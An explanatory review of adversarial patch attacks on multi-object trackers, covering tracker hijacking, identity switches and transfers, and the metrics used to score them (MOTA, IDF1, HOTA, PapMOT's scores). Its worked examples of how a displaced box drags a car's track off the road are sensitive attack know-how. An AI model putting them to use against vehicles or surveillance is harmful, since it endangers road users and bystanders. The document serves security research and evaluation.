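# Adversarial patches against multi-object tracking: false identities, broken tracks and how the damage is measured

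## How a multi-object tracker keeps identities, and the ways it can fail

Multi-object tracking (MOT) is the computer-vision task of finding every object of some kind in a video, usually people or vehicles, and keeping the same identity number on each from frame to frame. Surveillance systems use it to follow a person through a scene, and self-driving cars use it to work out where nearby vehicles and pedestrians are heading. A tracker outputs a set of tracks, each of which is a running record of one object's identity number, position and velocity, and in some systems a description of its appearance.

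An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed or shown on a screen, that an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision system fail. Early physical attacks on surveillance mostly targeted detectors, which draw boxes around objects in single images, according to a review by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*. Trackers, by contrast, combine evidence from many frames, so one bad box often has no effect. But they also carry information forward, so a bad box that does affect the tracker can cause errors after the pattern has stopped working. The outcome depends on how the tracker handles each new frame.

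### One frame, step by step

Most of the trackers discussed here use tracking-by-detection, in which a detector draws boxes in each frame and a separate step links the boxes over time. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as still a leading approach. The basic version is SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking), and *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (Adžemović, 2025) explains its steps in detail.

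For each frame, the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. SORT discards the boxes that score below a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer false boxes but loses more real objects.

The tracker then predicts where each existing track should be in the current frame. It uses a Kalman filter, an estimator that stores the box's centre, area and aspect ratio, and the rates at which the centre and area are changing. SORT's filter assumes constant velocity. If a person's centre was at pixel 400 in the last frame and was moving right at 5 pixels a frame, the filter predicts 405.

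Next, the tracker matches detections to tracks, a step called association. It scores every possible pair of a track and a detection. In SORT, the score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the track's predicted box and the detected box, which is the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical boxes. The tracker rules out pairs below a minimum IoU. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then pairs tracks with detections one to one so that the total IoU is as high as possible.

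An invented example shows why it matters that the algorithm optimizes the total. Two people, numbered 1 and 2, walk to the right, one partly in front of the other. All the boxes are 60 pixels wide and have the same height and vertical position, so only their horizontal positions matter. Both people have just sped up, which puts the detections ahead of the predictions. Detection A is person 1 and detection B is person 2.

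| IoU | Detection A (pixels 112 to 172) | Detection B (pixels 136 to 196) |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1, predicted at 100 to 160 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Track 2, predicted at 120 to 180 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Track 1 and detection A, for instance, share 48 pixels of width out of the 72 they cover together, and 48/72 is 0.67. The largest overlap in the table belongs to a wrong pair, track 2 with detection A, so a tracker that took the best pair first would swap the two people's identity numbers. The Hungarian algorithm instead chooses the pairing with the largest total overlap. The correct pairing totals 0.67 + 0.58 = 1.25 and the swapped one 0.76 + 0.25 = 1.01, so both people keep their numbers. But if detection A were five pixels further to the right, the totals would be 1.14 and 1.15, and the numbers would swap.

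After matching, the filter corrects each track with its detection:

new position = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. With K at one half, track 1 in the example ends up at 106 to 166. The filter also raises its estimate of the person's speed, because the detection was ahead of the prediction. K depends partly on a setting for how noisy the detector is. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a low noise setting pulls the track close to the new detection, while a high one keeps it close to the filter's prediction. Either way, a displaced box changes the stored velocity as well as the position, which shifts the predictions for later frames.

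### Starting and ending a track

Matching usually leaves some detections or tracks unmatched. An unmatched detection might be a person who has just walked into view or a mistake by the detector. An unmatched track might belong to someone who has left or someone behind a pillar. In both cases, the tracker waits for more frames before deciding.

Jia and colleagues call the two waiting times the hit count, H, and the reserved age, R. The tracker starts a track only after an object appears in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false boxes. It deletes a track only after R frames without a matching detection, so brief misses don't end the track. Their recommended setting is 0.2 times the frame rate for H and 2 times the frame rate for R. At 30 frames per second, H is 6 frames (0.2 seconds) and R is 60 frames (2 seconds).

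These figures deserve some caution because later estimates of how hard a tracker is to attack rely on them. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019) chose them in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* because they gave their own tracker the best accuracy on the training videos of one pedestrian benchmark. Jia and colleagues say that real deployments usually use smaller values for both. Other trackers differ widely. By default, SORT needs 3 frames to start a track and ends one after a single missed frame, so it cannot maintain a track through a long occlusion with those settings.

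No setting of H and R prevents every failure. A small H turns false boxes into tracks sooner, while raising it makes a real object wait longer for an ID number. A large R preserves a person's identity while they are hidden, but it also keeps a wrong track for just as long.

### Two trackers that recur in the attack literature

ByteTrack matches detections to tracks in two rounds, starting with the high-score boxes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) observed in *ByteTrack* that a low score often means a half-hidden person. In their example, a pedestrian's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as an occlusion develops, and a tracker with a fixed threshold loses the track. ByteTrack keeps nearly all the boxes and splits them at a score of 0.6. It first matches the high-score boxes to tracks, using IoU or appearance. It then matches the low-score boxes to the remaining tracks using IoU alone,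 since the appearance of a half-hidden or blurred person is unreliable. In the standard benchmark set-up, it rejects any match with an IoU under 0.2. It discards low-score boxes that match nothing, starts new tracks only from unmatched high-score boxes, and keeps lost tracks for 30 frames.

The split at 0.6 matters to an attacker because a false box that scores below it can't start a new identity and can only be matched to a track left over from the high-score round. But if a patch creates a false box above 0.6 and also pushes the wearer's own score below 0.6, the false box can be matched to the wearer's track before the wearer's real box enters the matching.

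FairMOT relies mainly on appearance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *FairMOT*, built a single network that finds objects and also produces a re-identification feature for each one, a vector of 128 numbers describing how the object looks, which the network reads off at the object's centre. Two boxes of the same person should give similar vectors even if the person has moved a long way between them. The matching cost is

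D = 0.98 × D_r + 0.02 × D_m

where D_r is the distance between the appearance vectors and D_m is the distance between the predicted and detected boxes, scaled by the filter's uncertainty. Motion has a tiny weight in the sum but still sets a hard limit, because FairMOT makes the cost infinite when D_m is too large. Whatever remains unmatched goes through a further round based on IoU, and lost tracks again last 30 frames. FairMOT also updates each track's stored appearance at every match, which means that a corrupted feature can linger in the record much as a false velocity does.

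Query-propagation trackers such as MOTR carry each object's identity from frame to frame as a learned vector, instead of matching boxes by how much they overlap. An attack designed for these trackers has to corrupt those vectors, as the one in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) does.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. A tracker's input is video, and there are two main ways to alter it. A digital perturbation makes small changes directly to the pixels of a video file or stream. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, object that this assumes an attacker who can read and rewrite the camera feed. An attacker with that access could do plenty of other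 damage too. An adversarial patch stays within a small area and can be as conspicuous as it needs to be, so an attacker can print it and carry it past the camera without needing access to the computer.

An adversarial patch can be a printed object or a digital edit to video. Jia and colleagues altered only a small area on the back of a car in recorded driving videos, and left physical tests to future work. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PapMOT*, printed their patches on foam boards 50 centimetres square.

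Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including a neural network's structure and parameters, and can therefore calculate how each change to the input will change the output. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, so they usually optimise the attack on a different model and rely on the target making the same mistake, which is called transfer. Long and colleagues, for example, trained patches for FairMOT and then tried them in the real world on ByteTrack.

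An attacker may know every parameter of the detector but not the values of H and R, or the reverse, so it helps to ask which part of the tracker the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the association algorithm. In their attack, the attacker walks or drives along a path that disrupts the matching, without interfering with the detector.

### Six failures

Papers in this field use overlapping names for tracking failures, so this section defines each name using the same two people, numbered 1 and 2.

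Some errors can be identified from a single frame. The detector misses an object when person 1 is in view but gets no box, and it produces a false box when it draws one where there is no separate object. Neither error necessarily affects identities. Track 1 survives a miss shorter than R frames, and person 1 keeps the same number if they are near the predicted position when detections resume. A false box does not affect identities if it matches no track and disappears before H frames have passed.

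A phantom identity is a numbered track that does not correspond to a separate object. It usually arises when a false box persists for H frames and the tracker gives it a new number, such as 3 in a scene with two people. Adžemović lists this as a false positive track and classes it as an association error, although the error starts in the detector.

Tracker hijacking targets an existing track. The attacker suppresses person 1's real box and supplies a displaced one, close enough to track 1's predicted position to match. Track 1 follows the displaced box, and its estimated velocity becomes wrong. If the track has drifted far enough by the time the real box returns, the two no longer match, and person 1 is left without a track.

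An identity switch occurs when the tracker changes the number it has assigned to a real object. *MOTChallenge* (2020), which describes a standard benchmark for pedestrian tracking, counts a switch whenever a real target matches a different track from its last known one. The count does not show what happened to the old number, which may have ended with its track, stayed on a track moving across empty pavement, or passed to another person.

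An identity transfer occurs when a person's old number ends up on somebody else. Wang and colleagues define it with an attacker and a target, who each have their own number before some moment τ. From τ onwards, the target has the attacker's old number and the attacker no longer does. Every transfer includes at least one switch, because the target's number changes, but a switch can occur without a transfer.

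The boundary between switching and transfer can be hard to apply to published attacks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, use digital noise to make a tracker confuse two pedestrians whose paths cross. Wang and colleagues classify this as switching because the attack does not necessarily preserve either original number. Yet in Lin and colleagues' own illustration, the pedestrians numbered 19 and 24 swap numbers and stay swapped until the end of the video, which is a transfer in both directions. Classifying the outcome of each trial is safer than giving a whole method one label.

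### A false box that takes a real person's number

The hardest case for these definitions, and the central one for patches, is when a patch produces a false box that overlaps the wearer's real box. Suppose the wearer has number 1, the boxes are again 60 pixels wide, and track 1 is predicted at 100 to 160. The real box, at 112 to 172, has an IoU of 0.67 with the prediction, and the false box, at 92 to 152, has an IoU of 0.76. Many detectors delete near-duplicate boxes, but these two have an IoU of only 0.50 with each other, so suppose that both survive.

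The tracker has two candidate boxes for one track. It matches the false box to the track, so that box takes number 1. The real box is left unmatched, and after the H frames the tracker starts a new track for it as number 3. Long and colleagues designed their patch to cause this kind of mismatch.

Four of the six names apply here. The displaced box is a false box, and track 1 has been hijacked because it left the person to follow that box. The person has had an identity switch, from 1 to 3. Number 1 is now a phantom identity, though an unusual one because it used to belong to a real object. There is no identity transfer, because number 1 did not pass to another real object, and there is no missed object as long as the detector keeps drawing the person's real box.

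A patch that fools only the detector can create phantom identities without causing an identity switch. In Long and colleagues' illustration of an earlier patch of this type, fake identities appear in the scene but the wearer is still number 1. For anyone following the wearer, this is a much smaller problem than a switch.

A benchmark score may not show whether a person's track follows the real box or a false one. *MOTChallenge* notes that when several output boxes cover the same target, the evaluation pairs the target with only one of them. If the false box still overlaps the person enough, the evaluation can keep pairing the person with track 1 and count the real box, track 3, as a false positive.

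### What the failures mean in use

Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that in surveillance, a missed person can mean an alarm never sounds, and false boxes can flood the system or distract its operators. A phantom identity lasts longer than a stray box and would inflate any count of the people present. A hijacked track records a false path. An identity switch splits a person's history in two, so an operator following number 1 has to find that person again. A transfer is worse because number 1 stays on the screen, attached to a bystander, and nothing seems wrong. Wang and colleagues list wrongful accusation and the escape of a suspect as possible results.

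In a self-driving car, a module uses the tracks to predict where everything will go next, and the car plans its path from those predictions. A brief miss or false box should do little harm. A longer miss removes a real obstacle from the plan, and a phantom identity adds a false one that the car may brake for. After an identity switch, the prediction for that object restarts from a short history. After a transfer, it starts from another object's history, which Wang and colleagues identify as a source of wrong trajectory predictions.

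Hijacking has the most detailed driving scenarios. In one, Jia and colleagues imagine a patch on a parked car that drags its track towards the middle of the road. An approaching vehicle registers this as a car cutting in and brakes hard, and the driver behind may run into it. With R at 60 frames, the false track can last two seconds. In the other scenario, the patch is on the car in front, whose track slides off the road, leaving the real car untracked for H frames, or 200 milliseconds. Jia and colleagues inferred both outcomes from errors produced in recorded video, and no vehicle braked or crashed in the study. The cut-in looks more serious because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 28 metres in two seconds but less than 3 metres in 200 milliseconds. Such a brief loss of tracking would matter mainly to a car already following too closely.

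## How damage to tracking is measured

Researchers measure the effect of an attack on a tracker in two main ways. They can run the tracker on a whole video with and without the attack and compare its benchmark scores, or they can attack one chosen object and check whether a particular failure occurred. The two methods can give very different results, since an attack that reliably breaks one object's track may barely change the benchmark score. The score can also fall sharply without any object's identity number changing.

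The differences are easy to check by hand on an invented video. It has 100 frames and ten people who are always in view, which makes 1,000 true boxes. Without an attack, the tracker makes no mistakes. In the attack, person 1 wears a patch that adds one false box to each frame, and the tracker gives the false boxes the number 11. In one version of the attack, everyone keeps their number. In the other, person 1 and the false box swap numbers at frame 51 and stay swapped.

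### MOTA

Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, introduced MOTA, short for multiple object tracking accuracy. It compares the tracker's output with the ground truth, a record of where each object really was. In each frame, the evaluation pairs true boxes with tracker boxes one to one, and accepts a pair only if the boxes overlap enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. A true box with no partner is a miss (FN, for false negative), and a tracker box with no partner is a false positive (FP). Each identity switch (IDSW) counts as an error too. With GT as the number of true boxes in the video,

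MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

A perfect tracker scores 1, usually written as 100. There is no lower limit, because a tracker can output any number of false boxes.

If the false boxes in the invented video overlap person 1 too little to count as a match, they add 100 false positives, and MOTA falls to 90.0. The swap counts as one more error, so losing the person's identity for half the video lowers MOTA by a further tenth of a point, to 89.9.

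With real trackers too, MOTA mainly rewards drawing the right boxes. In *HOTA*, Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) found that for the ten best trackers on the MOT17 pedestrian benchmark, misses and false positives outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average. Across 175 trackers, a version of MOTA that leaves out switches explained more than 99% of the variation in the full score.

MOTA also counts one error for a switch no matter how long the wrong number lasts. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen considered giving each person one best-fitting number for the whole video and counting an error in every frame where the number differs. They rejected this because the error count for a single swap would depend on when it happened. Under their rule, when a tracker corrects a switch, the correction counts as another error. If person 1 and the false box swap back at frame 61, the person has the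 wrong number for only ten frames, yet MOTA is 89.8, lower than for the permanent swap.

### IDF1

To compute IDF1, the evaluation pairs each real person with at most one of the tracker's ID numbers for the entire video, an approach that Bernardin and Stiefelhagen rejected. It chooses the pairing that leaves the fewest boxes unmatched. Boxes that match under this pairing are identity true positives (IDTP). The remaining true boxes are identity false negatives (IDFN), and the tracker's remaining boxes are identity false positives (IDFP).

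IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

*MOTChallenge* also reports the two components of this score separately. Identification precision is the share of the tracker's boxes that are correctly identified, and identification recall is the share of ground-truth boxes that are correctly identified.

With false boxes alone, IDF1 in the invented video is 95.2. After the swap, person 1 has spent 50 frames under each of two numbers, and only the frames under one of them count as correct. That leaves 950 identity true positives, and IDF1 drops to 90.5. The swap lowers IDF1 by 4.8 points but MOTA by only 0.1. IDF1 also reflects recovery. If the numbers are swapped back after ten frames, it is 94.3.

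IDF1 is higher the longer the tracker keeps one number on each person, but the score depends on when a mistake happens. A swap at frame 91 would lower it by about 1 point instead of 4.8, although the tracker makes the same mistake. Luiten and colleagues also object that correct boxes can lower the score. Suppose there are no false boxes and an attack hides person 1 for good at frame 51. IDF1 is then 97.4. If the tracker instead keeps following the person under a new number, IDF1 falls further, to 95.0, because the second half of the track counts against it twice, as missing true boxes and as extra tracker boxes.

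### HOTA

Luiten and colleagues designed HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) to give detection and association equal weight. It pairs boxes frame by frame, as MOTA does, but judges identity over the whole video. The detection part counts matched pairs as true positives (TP):

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

The association part uses three counts for each matched pair, c, which joins a person to a tracker ID. TPA is the number of frames in which that person and that ID are matched. FNA is the number of the person's other true boxes, which the tracker missed or gave a different ID. FPA is the number of other tracker boxes with that ID, whether on somebody else or on nothing.

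A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

AssA is the average of A(c) over all matched pairs, and

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

The evaluation repeats this at 19 overlap thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, and averages the results, so HOTA also rewards boxes that fit well.

After the swap, each of person 1's matched pairs has a TPA, FNA and FPA of 50, so A(c) is one third. The other nine people still score 1.

| Invented video | MOTA | IDF1 | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
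|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| False boxes, numbers unchanged | 90.0 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| False boxes, swap at frame 51 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 92.1 |

DetA and AssA are more informative separately than when combined into HOTA. False boxes alone lower DetA and leave AssA at 100, while the swap lowers only AssA. *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, which uses HOTA as its main score, reports both kinds of damage. One of its digital attacks on the tracker MOTR lowered HOTA on MOT17 from 58.6 to 45.9. AssA fell from 70.4 to 42.2 while DetA rose slightly, so nearly all the damage was to identities. The switch rate would have been a poor guide to this damage, since it rose only from 7.2 to 8.8. Another attack, on a related tracker called Samba, lowered HOTA on the denser MOT20 benchmark by a similar amount, from 62.5 to 46.9, but DetA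 fell from 47.8 to 12.4 and AssA by 17 points.

HOTA is also better suited to comparing attacks filmed by cameras with different frame rates. In an example from Luiten and colleagues, a tracker films the same scene and makes one identity switch at each of two frame rates. MOTA is 0.99 at 40 frames per second and 0.90 at 4, because at the lower rate the error is divided by fewer ground-truth boxes. HOTA is 0.707 at both rates.

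HOTA is less suitable for judging how well a self-driving car was tracking objects at a given moment, because each frame's association score also depends on later frames. Luiten and colleagues therefore define an online version that uses only the frames up to that moment.

### When the false box passes for the person

The scores in the table hold only if the false box overlaps person 1 too little to count as a match. A patch designed to steal an identity number, however, is meant to produce a false box that closely overlaps the real one. In the earlier worked example, the two boxes had an IoU of 0.50, which just meets the common threshold.

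The evaluation can then keep pairing person 1 with number 1, even though that number has moved to the false box. MOTA's rules require this while the old pairing remains valid, so the evaluation records no switch. MOTA stays at 90.0 and IDF1 at 95.2, the same as if no number had changed. IDF1 is unaffected because number 1 still overlaps person 1 in every frame. HOTA is less exposed to this problem because its stricter thresholds rule out the false box, so the swap counts.

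A false box can take over a person's identity number without affecting MOTA, IDF1 or the switch count, and this is more likely the more closely the box fits the person. Only a record of which box carries the number would show whether it had been taken.

### Judging one attacked object

Jia and colleagues measured tracker hijacking on one labelled target vehicle in each of 20 driving clips, rather than with a whole-video score. They called an attack successful if, after the attack ended, the vehicle's detected box could no longer be matched to any existing track. Their main measure was the smallest number of frames in which the attack had to fool the detector, which they found by attacking one frame after another until the attack succeeded.

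The frame count is useful because it shows how long an attack must keep working, and brief success in front of a moving car is far easier than success that lasts for seconds. It also allows a comparison with patches that only hide an object, which generally have to work for about R frames. However, the count depends on direction, because pulling a track against its current motion takes fewer frames than pulling it further in the same direction. Jia and colleagues therefore fixed the direction for each scenario, pulling the tracks of parked cars towards the middle of the road and those of moving cars off it.

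The success condition does not require the stray track to end up anywhere dangerous or measure how long the false track lasts, though a victim would care about both. With 20 clips, each one accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. The stated condition also differs slightly from the published algorithm, which stops as soon as the vehicle no longer matches its *original* track. The two agree when there are no other tracks nearby, but in traffic the vehicle might match a neighbouring track, which would satisfy the algorithm and not the stated condition.

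Jia and colleagues urge future researchers to evaluate attacks by tracking accuracy instead of detection accuracy. This is good advice, but a whole-video score can make a hijack look minor. In a version of the invented video with ten cars instead of the people and no patch-wearer, an attack in frames 51 to 53 replaces one car's real box with a displaced one. With H at 6, the car then has no track for six more frames and returns under a new number at frame 60. If the displaced boxes are too far off to match, the attack causes nine misses, three false positives and one switch. MOTA falls by only 1.3 points, to 98.7, but IDF1 falls by 4.7 points because the car loses its original number for half the video.

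The loss is very small in crowded scenes. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* gives MOT20's average density as about 150 objects per frame. In a 100-frame video at that density, the same hijack would lower either score by less than half a point, even if the tracker kept reporting the stray track until the end. That small drop would not reflect the danger to a driver behind the hijacked car.

### Why a switch count cannot identify the failure

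Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of both hijacking and identity switching count an attack as successful if the target ends up with a different number. This test does not record where the old number went, so it cannot distinguish a hijack from a transfer.

Adding up switches over the whole video does not help. Suppose attackers hijack two of the ten people at frame 51, and both continue under new numbers, 11 and 12, while their old numbers disappear. In another video, the same two people swap numbers at frame 51. Leaving out any brief misses or false boxes, the scores are:

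| Invented video | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people get new numbers | 2 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.9 |
| Two people swap numbers | 2 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 93.1 |

The switch count, MOTA and IDF1 are the same for the new numbers and the swap. HOTA differs because FPA counts the frames in which a number is assigned to the wrong person. Luiten and colleagues also define association precision, the average of TPA / (TPA + FPA), which isolates this error. It is 100 for the new numbers and 90 for the swap. They single it out as important for predicting short-term motion.

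Even association precision does not distinguish a stray identity number on a person from one on a false box, so Wang and colleagues directly check the numbers assigned to the attacker and the target. In their simulations, an attack succeeds only if the two swap numbers and stay swapped. In tests with people walking in front of a real camera, an attack succeeds if either person's original number ends up on the other. This condition is looser because a tracker may briefly lose someone who is hidden behind another person.

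Both conditions are stricter than an ordinary switch, but they differ from each other, so a success rate from the study's simulations would not measure quite the same thing as a success rate from its real-world trials.

### The three PapMOT scores

Long and colleagues proposed three new scores along with PapMOT, their printed-patch attack. They criticized earlier evaluations of attacks for measuring effects on identity numbers while largely ignoring detection, and for covering only one or a few victims, even though an attack on one person can also disturb the boxes and identity numbers of people nearby.

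Their tracking attack success rate (TASR) measures the damage to the whole system relative to the share of boxes attacked:

TASR = (fall in MOTA + fall in IDF1) / (2 × share of boxes attacked)

A high value is meant to show that an attacker can do a lot of harm by compromising few targets. The identity obfuscation rate (IOR) is about numbers alone:

IOR = identity switches / (N / T)

N is the number of frames in the video and T is the number of consecutive frames attacked. Long and colleagues treat N/T as the maximum possible number of switches, which amounts to allowing one switch for each attacked stretch. The specific target attack success rate combines both kinds of error. It is STASR in the formula and SATSR in the paper's tables:

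STASR = (rise in false positives + rise in switches) / (N/T + attacked boxes)

In the invented video with the patch, 100 of the 1,000 boxes are under attack, a share of 0.1. If no identity number changes, MOTA falls by 10.0 and IDF1 by 4.8, so TASR is (10.0 + 4.8) / (2 × 0.1), or about 74.

| Invented video | TASR | STASR, T = 10 | STASR, T = 100 | IOR, T = 10 | IOR, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
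| False boxes, numbers unchanged | 73.8 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 0 | 0 |
| False boxes, swap at frame 51 | 98.1 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 10 | 100 |

An attack that changes nobody's identity number still gets three quarters of the TASR of one that does, and the two attacks' STASR scores are nearly the same. Long and colleagues' comparison shows the same pattern. Against ByteTrack on MOT17, an earlier patch aimed only at the detector scored 61.4 on TASR and 76.7 on STASR, but 7.4 on IOR. Of the three metrics, IOR is therefore the one to use for measuring whether people lost their identity numbers.

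IOR depends heavily on T. A single switch counts as 10% if T is 10 and 100% if T is 100. For a patch that is always in view, 100 seems the natural choice, but the paper's main text doesn't give the value used for its tables. The IOR figures can still rank attacks within a table, provided that T was the same for all of them, but readers can't convert them into switches per person or per minute. As written, the formula also includes every switch in the video, even those the tracker would have made without an attack.

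Dividing by N/T also favours long attacks over efficient ones. The three-frame hijack causes one switch with T = 3, so its IOR is 3%, while a patch that needs all 100 frames to cause one switch has an IOR of 100%. TASR instead favours efficient attacks. The hijack attacks only three of the 1,000 boxes, and dividing by such a small share gives a TASR of about 1,000.

That result also shows that TASR isn't the share of trials that worked, as a success rate usually is. STASR can exceed 100 too. If the patch produced two false boxes per frame instead of one, with no number changed, TASR would be 145 and STASR, with T at 10, would be 182. STASR also ignores misses, so a patch that hid its wearer in all 100 frames would score zero.

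The share of boxes attacked depends partly on how an attacked object is defined. Long and colleagues count an object as attacked if it overlaps another with an IoU above 0.2. If that rule brought in a neighbour of person 1 throughout the invented video, the share would double and TASR would fall from 74 to 37. Their main comparison sets the share at one half, so TASR equals the fall in MOTA plus the fall in IDF1. PapMOT's TASR of 94.6 against ByteTrack on MOT17 therefore means that the two scores fell by a combined 94.6 points, not that the attack worked 94.6% of the time. It does not show how much of the fall came from lost identities.

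### Newer proposals

Work from 2025 and 2026 starts to separate these effects. Wang and colleagues provide a direct test for transfers, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* reports detection and association scores side by side. Dela Cruz and colleagues propose five stages for testing physical attacks on surveillance systems. Testing starts digitally on a single model, moves on to printed or worn patches in a laboratory, and then varies the distance and camera. The fourth stage adds identity scores and success over many frames, and the fifth adds thermal cameras and attacks that the wearer can switch on. Dela Cruz and colleagues find that most papers cover only the early stages.

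The ladder sets out the conditions to test but does not give a formula for scoring the result. For a patch attack on a multi-object tracker, the most useful addition would be a simple log of each trial that records the wearer's ID number before and after the attack, and what the tracker had attached the old number to by then.

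## How a few fooled frames can pull a track off its object

The simplest way for a patch to attack a self-driving car's vision is to hide an object from the detector. Trackers prevent much of the damage by keeping a track alive through missed detections. In tracker hijacking, the attacker briefly shifts the object's detected box instead, and the tracker's motion estimate then moves the track off the object. Jia and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and found that two or three fooled frames were usually enough. That result depends on the patch making the detector draw the false box the attacker intended. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the original patches seldom did so and presented a far more reliable method.

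### Why hiding an object does little

If a patch makes the detector miss the car ahead, the Kalman filter keeps moving the car's track at its last known velocity, so the planner still receives a car in roughly the right place. The tracker deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a matching detection, and a single match restarts the count. With R at 60 and video at 30 frames per second, the patch has to keep the car undetected for two seconds without a break.

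Jia and colleagues conclude that a hiding attack must succeed in more than 59 of every 60 frames, or 98.3%. In the best road test they cite, Zhao and colleagues achieved a 72% success rate with a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour.

Even a patch that fools the detector in 98.3% of frames would often fail to fool it 60 times in a row. If every frame were an independent trial, the probability of 60 straight successes would be (59/60)^60, or about 36%. Raising that probability to 95% would require a success rate of 99.9% per frame. At a success rate of 72%, it would be about three in a billion.

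These probabilities are for a single stretch of 60 frames, and the patch has more chances to succeed if a car follows it for longer. At a success rate of 98.3% per frame, the first unbroken run of 60 fooled frames would take 105 frames on average, or 3.5 seconds.

In real video, a patch's success in one frame is not independent of its success in the next. It works better at some distances and angles than at others, so its successes and failures come in stretches. A patch that worked in every frame between 5 and 15 metres and never outside that range could have an average success rate of 50% and still get the track deleted. The longest unbroken run of successes is therefore a better measure of a hiding attack than the average success rate.

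The 60-frame figure also depends on the recommended setting. Jia and colleagues note that real deployments usually use a smaller R, and ran some of their tests with R at 5 and H at 2. With R at 5, a patch that had a 72% chance of fooling each frame, independently of the others, would get a track deleted after about 15 frames on average, or half a second.

A further assumption is that the tracker already has a track for the object. If a patch worked from the moment the object came into view, it would only have to prevent H detections in a row. With H at 6 and a 72% success rate, the first run of six detections would be completed after 96 seconds on average, again assuming independent frames. In practice, a patch on a distant car covers very few pixels, so the tracker will probably have started a track before the patch has any effect.

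An attacker who targets only the detector can also make it output many false boxes. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, did this in a driving simulator by adding noise to the whole camera image. They tested four SORT-type trackers with YOLOv3, a widely used detector. HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17, and the worst MOTA was −773%, or nearly nine errors for every true box. They conclude that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise tracking.

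The two findings are compatible, since the 60-frame argument is about erasing one object. Flooding requires access to the camera feed, and a fall in MOTA caused by false boxes does not show whether any particular car lost its track. When Wu and colleagues reused one noise pattern for every frame, the false boxes were mostly labelled as birds or chairs, which a vehicle tracker would often discard.

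### Moving the box

To hijack a track, the patch has to suppress the car's real box and produce a displaced one that still matches the track. The attacker wants the false box as far from the track's predicted box as matching allows, because a bigger gap adds more false velocity to the track.

The limit is easy to calculate when the two boxes are the same size and the shift is purely sideways. Two boxes 100 pixels wide, shifted by d pixels, share a width of 100 − d and together cover 100 + d, so

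IoU = (100 − d) / (100 + d)

If the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3, it accepts shifts of up to 53 pixels. Once the real box returns, the same threshold determines whether the hijack has worked. If the track's prediction is 60 pixels away from the car by then, its IoU with the real box is 0.25, and the tracker no longer matches them.

In an invented example, the car ahead stays in the same place in the image. When the tracker matches a detection to the track, its filter moves the track halfway towards the detection and adds 17.5% of the gap to the track's per-frame velocity. The attacker creates one false box 50 pixels to the right of the car, then hides the car for three frames.

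| Frame | Detector's output | Track's prediction (pixels right of the car) | IoU of prediction and real box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False box, 50 pixels to the right | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Nothing | 34 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Nothing | 43 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Nothing | 51 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Real box | 60 | 0.25 |

The false box moves the track 25 pixels to the right and gives it a velocity of 8.75 pixels per frame. If the attack stopped there, the real box would match in frame 2 and pull the track back. But the attack hides the object for three frames, and by then the track has drifted too far to match the real box.

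The attack would need only two frames if the attacker placed a second false box 50 pixels beyond the track's prediction in frame 2, because the next prediction would then be 76 pixels from the car. But the second false box would be 84 pixels from the real box and would barely overlap the car, and a patch most strongly influences detections close to it. Jia and colleagues therefore require every false box to overlap the patch.

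Their algorithm shifts the intended box step by step in the chosen direction and targets the last position where the box still matches the track and overlaps the patch enough. It then adjusts the patch's pixels until the detector should draw a box there, updates the track and moves on to the next frame. It stops when the car's real box no longer matches its original track. As in the table, only the first attacked frame needs a false box, and the attacker can just hide the car in the rest.

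The number of attacked frames needed to pull the track off the car depends on how quickly the filter responds to new detections. If it moved the track three quarters of the way to each detection and added half the gap to the velocity, the false box in frame 1 would put the next prediction 62.5 pixels from the car. One attacked frame would then be enough.

### After the attack stops

If the real box matches no track when it returns, the car goes untracked for H frames. In the example, H is 6, so the car gets a new track in frame 10. Meanwhile, the old track continues at its false velocity until R frames have passed since its last match. With R at 60, it could drift 550 pixels from the car, or five and a half times the car's width, unless it left the image or matched another object first.

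In the driving scenarios described earlier, the move-in attack (a patch on a parked car) is dangerous because of the ghost track, and the move-out attack (a patch on the car ahead) is dangerous because the real car's track is missing.

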